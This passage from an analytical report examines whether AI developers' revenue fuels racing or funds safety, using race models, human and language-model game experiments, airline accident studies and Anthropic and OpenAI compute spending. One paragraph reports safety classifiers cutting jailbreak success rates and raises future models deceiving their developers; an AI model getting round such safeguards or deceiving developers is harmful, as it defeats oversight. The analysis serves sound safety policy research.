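Slowing down allows more time for safety research, which lowers the hazard. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard, and Gan calls the required amount the hurdle:

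Hurdle = *N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *C* / (*C* + *N* × *S*)

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *k* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. Gan's baseline sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% and *k* = 7.5%. The contested prize is worth as much as all three secure stakes combined, so the last fraction is one half.

In the formula, a developer that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from receiving its money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. But it bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it will accept a month of delay only if the delay removes three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. This percentage refers to cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, so it isn't the same as 8.25 percentage points of risk.

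If a rule required every developer to keep the same research share, none could gain on a rival, and together they would accept a month of delay even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.25%. In Gan's calculation, the takeoff period then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% instead of 75%.

Changing the stakes in the formula shows how secure and contested income could affect the race:

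| Stakes | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Secure stakes doubled | 5.75% | Between 11% and 50% | Between 53% and 75% |
| Secure stakes tripled | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| Contested prize doubled | 10.75% | 95% | 81% |
| Both doubled | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |

The race slows when developers have more secure stakes and speeds up when the contested prize is larger. Doubling both has no effect on its pace, just as multiplying every profit by the same factor has no effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The two models describe competition in very different ways, so the shared result makes it more likely that the split between secure and contested income matters more than the total.

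Gan leaves customer income out of the developers' payoffs. This report applies Gan's formula to that income, which Gan does not do, by treating the secure stake as the value of long contracts and the prize as the value of customers who follow the best model. This may overstate the effect of secure income, since a real developer would already have spent part of that income before a catastrophe.

Leaving out customers also removes a reason to go slowly. Developers in the model start with 45% of their compute serving customers, and they can move almost all of it into research without losing any sales. In the row where the contested prize doubles, they do so and leave customers with nothing. A real developer would lose its revenue, and possibly its investors, long before that point.

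The effect of secure income also depends on the size of the prize, for which Gan assumes a value. The hurdle fits a race in which developers spend half their compute on research, but many combinations of prize and *k* would fit equally well. If the contested prize were worth nine times the combined secure stakes, and *k* were adjusted to keep the starting hurdle at 8.25%, doubling the secure stakes would lower the hurdle only to about 7.6%.

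Changing the contested prize's relative size has less effect when the starting level of danger is lower. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the baseline hurdle is about 1.7%, and doubling the secure stakes would lower it to about 1.4%. The effect is smaller because the contested prize makes up a smaller part of the hurdle.

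### What more safety research and more rivals do

Gan's model is also relevant to the argument that revenue reduces risk by paying for safety research. In the baseline, each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety. If every developer had to spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, the most they could then spend. If they also faced a common limit on capability research, the chance would be about 4%.

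Better safety research produces a similar response. In the model, if each month of safety research taught developers 25% more and they kept their research share unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%, and the faster race cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. This is a reason to be cautious about measuring safety by spending.

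In the contest models without a safety choice, product income could keep followers in the race who would otherwise drop out, and Gan's results suggest that having more developers could be dangerous. Two racing developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research and have a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three spend 50% and have a 75% chance, and four spend 95% and have an 81% chance. Gan's baseline assumes that adding developers doesn't raise the total hazard when research shares stay the same, so the increase comes entirely from the larger research shares.

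Secure income at only one company would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than secure income throughout the industry. A developer with loyal customers may be able to hold back, but rivals that still have to win customers will keep racing. In Gan's calculation, if one of three developers cuts its research share to 5%, the others reduce theirs slightly, from 50% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 65%. If all three cut to 5%, it falls to 40%.

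### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the same payoffs per round as Han and colleagues' model without detection: 1 each if both players chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 for an Unsafe player against 0.6 for a Safe one. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

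The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which erased everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups. Losers always kept their round payoffs.

An average race should last nine rounds, so the final prize was worth about 11 points per round, several times the product income. The experiment therefore resembles Han and colleagues' short race. For players who make the same choice throughout, the expected earnings are:

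| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does best by matching the other player, and both do far better if they match on Safe. Many participants failed to coordinate on Safe. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found none. They added the 10% group later.

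The clearest pattern was that participants copied each other. After a participant played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if their opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the table, because staying Safe against an Unsafe opponent almost guarantees losing the prize.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly higher for leaders. Position in the race also wasn't random, because players who chose Unsafe more often tended to get ahead. A rival's risky behaviour seems to affect players' choices more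 than being behind does.

### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its choices followed the payoffs more closely than people's did.

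The effect of falling behind differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed, from 84% when leading to 87% when last. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to act as a risk-seeking executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place. They suspect this was because Unsafe choices had put those players in the lead.

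The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than position. Replacing the most cautious description of an executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a separate test of attitude to risk barely predicted how they played.

Some models may not have followed the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from a different family, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable. The results are evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions, but only weak evidence of how companies would behave.

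### The comparison that the experiments leave out

Both experiments kept round payoffs constant, so neither shows whether product income makes players more careful or more reckless. An Unsafe choice also brought both more immediate income and faster progress towards the prize, so the results cannot show which attracted players. Players could not lose customers by being caught choosing Unsafe, although product income has most of its effect through detection in Han and colleagues' model.

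A small change to the experiment would test the difference between secure and contested revenue. With a maximum risk of 60%, every player would receive an extra 10 points per round, regardless of who was ahead, but would lose them in a setback. Safe would then be the better choice whatever the opponent did. Against an Unsafe opponent, for example, a player would expect about 95 points from always choosing Safe and 63 from always choosing Unsafe.

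Now suppose the faster player in that round gets the extra 10 points, and players who move at the same speed split them. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player would earn 5.4 points by choosing Safe and about 45 by choosing Unsafe. The extra income would give players a stronger reason to copy a reckless opponent in this version, although the same amount would make them careful in the other.

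## Whether richer firms buy more safety or more speed

In Han and colleagues' model, developers earn product income but never spend it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to AGI in which each firm must divide its budget between speed and safety. Airlines provide evidence on whether richer companies are safer in practice, because their profits vary widely and their accidents are hard to conceal.

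### Dividing a budget

In the model, money spent on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while money spent on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its money into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

The model also has a critical number of firms above which their expected payoff from AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

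More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, because firms spend part of the extra money on speed. Extra resources also lower the chance of doom once AGI arrives if there are fewer than the critical number of firms, but raise it if there are more. UChicago Harris describes the case with fewer firms as one in which developers have room to spend more on safety alongside capability. This explains how they can afford more safety, but not why firms in a crowded market would use the same money differently.

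### Why the number of firms matters

A simpler model with invented numbers gives the same pattern and suggests a reason for it. Suppose each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed. Its yearly rate of building AGI is *x* times its resources, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. The risk from a firm's AGI therefore depends on how the firm divides its resources, not on how much it has. The first firm to build AGI gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 1 if there is. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and each chooses the share that is best for it given the others' choices.

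A firm that worked alone and spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to build AGI with resources of 0.1, and one year with resources of 1.

| Firms | Resources per firm | Chance of doom once AGI arrives | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm when it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 24% | 21 years | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | 2.3 years | 0.18 |
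| 3 | 0.1 | 25% | 13 years | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 27% | 6 years | −0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 29% | 7 months | −0.17 |

The last column gives the value before anyone knows which firm will win. The critical number here is three.

A firm decides how much to rush by comparing the payoff from building AGI itself with what it can expect from staying in the race. With two firms, AGI does each firm more good than harm on average. Extra resources bring AGI closer, which makes staying in the race more valuable, so a firm gains less by rushing and moves some of its budget to safety. With six firms, AGI does each firm more harm than good on average. Extra resources bring that harm closer and make staying in the race less valuable, so a firm has more to gain from winning and moves some of its budget to speed.

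The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the assumptions. But in the two-firm case, making the firms richer raises the chance of doom over the first ten years from 9% to 21%, because AGI is much more likely to arrive in that time. Looking only at the danger once AGI arrives misses this increase. If society needs those years to prepare, the earlier arrival is a drawback of higher revenue, even in a market where richer firms are more careful.

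Counting the leading developers is not enough to tell whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number. In the simpler model, that number is 2 plus the ratio of the winner's gain to each firm's loss in a catastrophe, and nobody knows either value. If the loss were a quarter of the gain, the critical number would be six. If the loss were ten times the gain, it would be just over two, and three developers would already be too many.

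UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Their behaviour fits a market with too many firms, but it would also make sense if executives believed that AGI is dangerous but still worth building, or if each trusted only their own company to build it. Coxon gave this last reason when describing his former colleagues at Anthropic.

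### What changes when the money comes from customers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take each firm's resources as given. This assumption fits a grant or a government's gift of computing power better than it fits product revenue. A developer that earns more from customers has a larger budget but may also have more to lose in a catastrophe or more to gain by being ahead.

The simpler model can include these effects. With three firms, raising each firm's resources from 0.1 to 1 alone leaves the chance of doom at 25%. If the extra money comes from secure revenue and doubles what each firm would lose in a catastrophe, the chance falls to 18%. If it comes from contested revenue and doubles what the winner gains, the chance rises to 31%. The budget is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what firms stand to lose or gain.

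The effect of resources also matters for policy. A limit on computing power would slow development in the full model, but it could make AGI more dangerous if there were few firms. Dziuda suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Product revenue could supply some of that support, but it could also help more companies stay in the market. In the extension of Grossman and Shapiro's model, for example, a follower that would otherwise have dropped out stayed in the race because there was a stage payoff for every firm.

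### How firmly the result depends on the model

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) classifies the model as static, like the 2013 model it builds on. In the paper's own model, firms compete over time. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps racing in the hope that the others will give up first.

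This is another reason to doubt that higher earnings make firms careful. If a firm weighs risk against profits, earning more by continuing may lead it to accept more risk before it wants to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's result, that multiplying every profit by the same number changes nothing, wouldn't hold for profits that a firm can collect before a disaster.

Economists also disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but additional players make the competition less reckless. The AGI model that Polborn and two other economists developed a year later reached the opposite conclusion about adding competitors.

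In the earlier model, catastrophe depends on whether an activity crosses a threshold, while in the later one it depends on how much the firms spend on safety. The later model is closer to the question of revenue because its firms must choose how to spend their money. Even so, the models' disagreement is a reason not to treat a critical number of firms as a fact about the AI industry.

Polborn also found that all players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible in equilibrium. If AI development works like this, revenue that makes most developers more careful might not improve safety as long as one developer remains reckless.

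Gan also found that if each additional developer adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, developers may put a smaller share of their compute into capability research as the industry grows. Total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases. A developer could therefore look more careful in its own accounts while the industry became more dangerous.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines with lower profits have more accidents. She followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Eleven of them left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, and nine began scheduled interstate flights after 1978.

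An airline's finances might affect its safety for three reasons. An airline short of cash may postpone maintenance or buy fewer new aircraft. One close to bankruptcy may take more risks because its owners have little left to lose. An airline that expects less future business may also spend less on its reputation. The first reason supports the argument that revenue funds safety, and the other two support the argument that profitable companies have more to lose.

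Rose measured profitability by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. She measured safety mainly by accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. Airlines averaged 1.35 accidents a year, but only 0.165 fatal ones, or about one every six years. These were too rare to analyse precisely on their own, so she combined them with non-fatal accidents.

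Her statistical model treats every flight as having a small chance of an accident:

Expected accidents = number of flights × accident rate

The accident rate depends on the airline's profitability and its operating conditions. Rose allowed for average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, the share of its flights that were international, and the harsh conditions in Alaska. She also allowed for changes over time, since better aircraft and air traffic control made flying safer for everyone.

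The main difficulty was that accidents can reduce profits. An airline that crashes an aircraft has to repair or replace it and pay damages and higher insurance premiums, and it may lose passengers. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of profits on safety, Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, which those accidents can't have affected. The delay is also realistic, because a cut in maintenance or training probably takes time to cause an accident.

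Rose found that airlines with lower profits had more accidents the next year, particularly if they were small or medium-sized. The pattern held in many versions of the analysis. Earlier studies had found little connection, but they were weaker tests because they covered only the largest domestic airlines over short periods before deregulation.

The result does not come from an experiment, and using the previous year's profits does not rule out a cause that lasts for several years, such as poor management that both loses money and neglects safety. Accident records for the whole American airline industry from 1955 to 1986 also show no evidence that industry-wide profits affected safety, although yearly totals can hide differences between good and bad airlines.

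Rose repeated the analysis with incidents, which are hazardous events that don't end in death, serious injury or major damage. In the 1980s, the airlines in her sample had about 87 incidents per million flights, compared with three accidents. But deciding whether an event counts as an incident takes judgement, and a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one. The same problem affects comparisons of AI developers, because a company that looks hard for failures and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

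### Airlines close to their profit targets

Later research complicates the idea that more profit means more safety. Madsen, of Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that airlines are safest when their results are much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% difference between an airline's results and its profitability goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. An airline 20% above or below its goal would thus be about 14% less likely to have an accident than one that had just met it.

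One possible explanation is that small savings matter most to an airline near its target, which could reach it by cutting some training or delaying some maintenance. The savings are unnecessary for an airline far above the target and too small for one far below it. Madsen doubted that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to meet a financial goal, which suggests that financial pressure affects safety through many smaller decisions.

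Madsen's finding conflicts with Rose's for airlines that are doing badly. In Rose's data, low profits went with more accidents, whereas in Madsen's, financial results far below target went with fewer. The studies cover different periods and measure different things, and an airline with a high margin can still miss an ambitious target. Madsen's study is also observational, so something else could have influenced both the airlines' results and their accidents.

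If Madsen is right, revenue growth may do little to relieve pressure on an AI developer, because managers and investors tend to raise their targets as a company grows. A developer whose sales double can be just as close to its target as before and have the same reason to release a model before the end of the quarter. The pressure would ease only if the developer had revenue that nobody had already planned to spend or promised to investors.

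### Whether AI developers would behave like airlines

The airline evidence that revenue funds safety is clearest for companies that are short of money. Rose found the strongest link among smaller airlines, which probably find it harder to borrow during a bad year. Extra revenue could similarly help a small AI developer that can't afford a proper testing team. The evidence is less relevant to Anthropic, whose cash reserves could already pay for more safety research. If Anthropic does too little of that research, the more likely reasons are that it lacks suitable researchers, doesn't know what would work, or doesn't want to lose time.

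Airlines also know much more than AI developers about how to buy safety. They can service aircraft more often, replace old equipment, hire experienced pilots and train their crews better. AI developers have similar fixes for some product faults, such as better tests for a coding assistant, but no reliable set of measures for reducing catastrophic risk. They know how to buy speed, because more chips and researchers usually produce stronger models. This favours the argument that revenue intensifies the race, since managers who have to justify a budget will find it easier to defend spending with a predictable return.

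The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires American airlines to meet safety standards however little they earn. Rose points out that market incentives alone decide safety spending only if an airline would choose to do more than the FAA demands. Otherwise, spending also depends on the cost of obeying the rules, the chance of getting caught breaking them and the size of the penalty. AI developers have fewer binding rules, so one that runs short of money can cut its safety work further than an airline could. Low earnings might therefore affect safety more in AI than in Rose's data. Having fewer rules also leaves a rich developer freer to spend nothing extra on safety.

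Passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to watch an airline's safety record and punish a poor one. Accidents happen often enough to provide some evidence, even if passengers struggle to compare airlines. This supports the view that companies with revenue have more to lose, but only for failures that customers and insurers can observe, which excludes most catastrophic risk from AI.

The airline data also show how hard it would be to test the effect on catastrophic risk directly. Rose had up to 30 years of records for each of 35 airlines, but too few fatal accidents to measure the effect of profits on them with any precision. AI has only a handful of leading developers, a few years of history and no catastrophes. Researchers will have to rely on spending, staffing and testing practices, which measure developers' safety efforts but not how well they work.

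The most important difference is that airlines aren't racing for a final prize. An airline that spends last year's profit on maintenance may grow more slowly, but no rival can use the delay to win the whole industry. An AI developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its current products could spend the same money on reaching AGI first, and every month of delay for safety could let a rival win. This supports the argument that revenue fuels racing and is a good reason not to assume that AI developers would respond to profits as airlines did.

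In a race, a comparison of rich and poor AI developers could also make revenue look dangerous even if revenue makes developers more careful, because the richest developer might be the one that took the most risks to get there. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe choices tended to put players ahead. To separate the effect of revenue from that of earlier risk-taking, researchers would need to follow the same developer before and after its income changed for a reason unrelated to its own speed. Drug companies provide some cases of this kind, and they too have to decide how much of their current income to spend on future products.

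## What AI developers have done with their revenue

Anthropic's share-sale filing shows in unusual detail how a frontier developer spends its product revenue. Sales now cover nearly all of the company's costs. Most of its compute is used for purposes other than serving paying customers, and a small part of that goes to safety research. OpenAI's and Google's spending is harder to trace, but outside estimates allow a rough comparison.

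### Anthropic's accounts

The registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 included accounts to the end of June. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table combines these figures with compute costs from Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies.

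| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Over the nine months, Anthropic's revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs, while OpenAI's covered 38% in 2025. Anthropic is the better case for studying the effects of revenue because it earned most of the money it spends. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

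Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Compute costs rose partly because Anthropic used $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year deals.

The accounts also give some indication of how secure the revenue is. Customers who stay with Anthropic spend much more than they did a year ago, and about 250 of them each spent more than $10 million in the past year. But Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, perhaps because rivals were cutting their own prices. Quarterly growth also fell from 144% to 47%. If Anthropic has to lower its prices to keep growing, its revenue is contested even if few customers have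 left.

### Where the compute goes

Gan calculated from the filing that at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

That remainder includes safety research as well as capability research, plus the cost of serving Claude to free users and Anthropic's own staff. The shares measure dollars, so they may differ from the shares of chips if Anthropic pays more for some chips than for others. Even so, the filing suggests that paying customers get much less than the 45% that Gan assumed for all customers in the paper's reference case.

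The customers' share of compute spending fell while revenue grew more than thirteenfold because each dollar of compute spent on customers brought in much more money. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Paying customers used at most $2.4 billion of that and paid $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for every dollar of compute they used. The 2025 figure was only about $1.70, based on Epoch AI's estimate, drawn from press reports, of $4.5 billion in revenue and $2.7 billion in compute for running models. The increase left Anthropic with far more money to spend on other things, and at least $6.5 billion of its compute spending in those six months went to uses other than serving paying customers.

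This is good evidence that product revenue has paid for a large expansion of research. It doesn't show that revenue caused the whole expansion, since Anthropic could have used outside capital instead. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has used a growing share of its compute to run models for users. In 2024, it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split for 2025 at roughly even.

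| Developer | Research and development | Running models for users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Gan) | At least 73%, including free users | At most 27%, paying customers only |

The two companies may be more alike than the table suggests. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI counts the cost of serving those who don't pay as spending on running models, while Gan includes it in the remainder. The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

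OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, even as research's share of its compute spending fell from three-quarters to a half. The company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Half of that is more than $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising business. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was using computing power equal to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The DeepMind figure could be as low as 1 million or as high as 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how many of Google's chips DeepMind uses. Even the lower figure would put DeepMind close to Anthropic, and Google could have paid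 for that much computing power without any revenue from AI subscriptions.

This supports the view that the race would continue without revenue from interim AI products. However, chatbots compete with Google's search engine, so the success of other companies' AI products may be one reason Google spends so much on its own.

Developers also pay one another. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic warns that its suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its business from what it buys. Cape Fear Advisors note that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, which also develops AI. Some of what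 customers pay one developer therefore funds its rivals' data centres, whereas models of AI races usually give each competitor a separate budget.

### Paying for compute years in advance

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur almost half of that total before the end of 2030. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is avoidable because it relates to deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on unmet conditions.

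Such deals make commercial sense. Compute costs much less under long contracts than at short notice, and Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply. The company can also afford the first payments. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

But the payments depend on sales continuing to grow. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion in a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion it has to pay under these contracts, and it would still have to cover staff and other costs. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its commitments. He adds that it could struggle to pay if demand for products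 such as Claude Code is close to its peak.

Fixed payments for compute make it more expensive to delay a model for safety testing. Suppose a developer has sales of $70 billion a year and spends $40 billion on compute and $20 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. It then delays a new model and loses a fifth of its sales to a rival. If it can also cut its compute bill by a fifth, it still makes a profit of $4 billion. If the bill is fixed, it loses $4 billion, so its managers have more reason to release the model on time.

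The contracts also weaken the argument that revenue gives a developer something to lose. Suppliers have the first claim on much of Anthropic's future income, so its owners would lose less in a disaster than the sales figures suggest.

A developer that has already paid for its chips can move some of them from capability research to safety research without spending more money, but it gives up whatever else those chips could have done. If customers are waiting for capacity, the quickest way to earn more may be to move chips from research to serving existing models, which would slow capability research.

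Anthropic seems unlikely to do that for long. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that view, Anthropic expects its research to win the sales that will pay for the compute.

### What goes to safety

Neither Gan's breakdown of the filing nor Nolan's report on the accounts gives a separate amount for safety. Gan leaves safety work in the remainder along with capability research. Investors can see from these figures how much Anthropic spent on renting chips at short notice, but not whether its safety research grew or shrank.

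Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute, and gives the company's own estimates as an example. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems took about 12%.

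Based on the accounts, if research took 73% of compute spending in the third quarter and safety took 6% of research compute, safety compute cost roughly $430 million that quarter, or about $1.7 billion a year, excluding salaries. This is close to what charitable funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. The estimate is too high if free users and internal use take up much of the remainder, and one week in July may not have been typical.

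The share spent on safety also depends on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count any research that makes models at all more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic's share could be well below 6% by that definition, because much of its safety research also improves its products. The paper suggests that developers publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they classify as safety, so that outsiders can judge the classification.

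A count of research compute also leaves out safeguards that run while customers use a model. Anthropic has developed classifiers, programs that screen for attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In an early evaluation, they cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% but required meaningful additional compute, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Spending on classifiers probably rises with sales, since more customers means more conversations to screen. The classifiers mostly address misuse, which can include catastrophic misuse, but they don't show whether a future model will deceive its developer.

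Anthropic devotes 6% of its compute to safety and expects its compute allocation to change if developers agree to slow down together. This suggests that competition influences the current allocation and that a lack of money isn't keeping the safety share at 6%.

The number of safety staff would be a useful check, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The best-known figure is still Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate for OpenAI, which covers only that company and comes from one of its critics.

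Independent ratings compare more companies but don't directly measure spending. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The grades are close even though the companies finance their research in very different ways. But the index relies heavily on what companies publish about their policies and practices, so it is weak evidence of how much they spend.

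### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people, over the next four years. This was probably the most specific promise a frontier developer had made about safety resources, and OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to use them.

The promise applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured at that time. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is about 21,000. Two years later OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million, so 21,000 would have been only 1.2% of the total. The promised amount may have been larger, since OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, but any fixed amount would have become a smaller share as the company's compute quadrupled each year.

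OpenAI doesn't appear to have delivered even the fixed amount while the team existed. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The report relied on anonymous sources, but Leike had written a few days earlier that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year period.

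A shortage of chips is a more plausible explanation than a lack of income, because OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly at the time. The safety team had to compete for chips with product launches and the next model. Revenue could eventually pay for more chips, but serving the growing number of customers required them immediately.

### Amounts, shares and speed

Three figures can describe a developer's safety effort, and they can move in different directions. The table shows a hypothetical developer whose research budget grows fivefold.

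| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety's share | 10% | 6% |
| Safety compute | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Capability compute | $3.6 billion | $18.8 billion |

This developer could announce that it had tripled its spending on safety, and a critic could reply that safety's share had fallen by two-fifths. Both would be right, but neither figure shows how quickly the developer's models are becoming more powerful, which determines how much time safety researchers have.

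Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as it was a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The doubling is a rough estimate because METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

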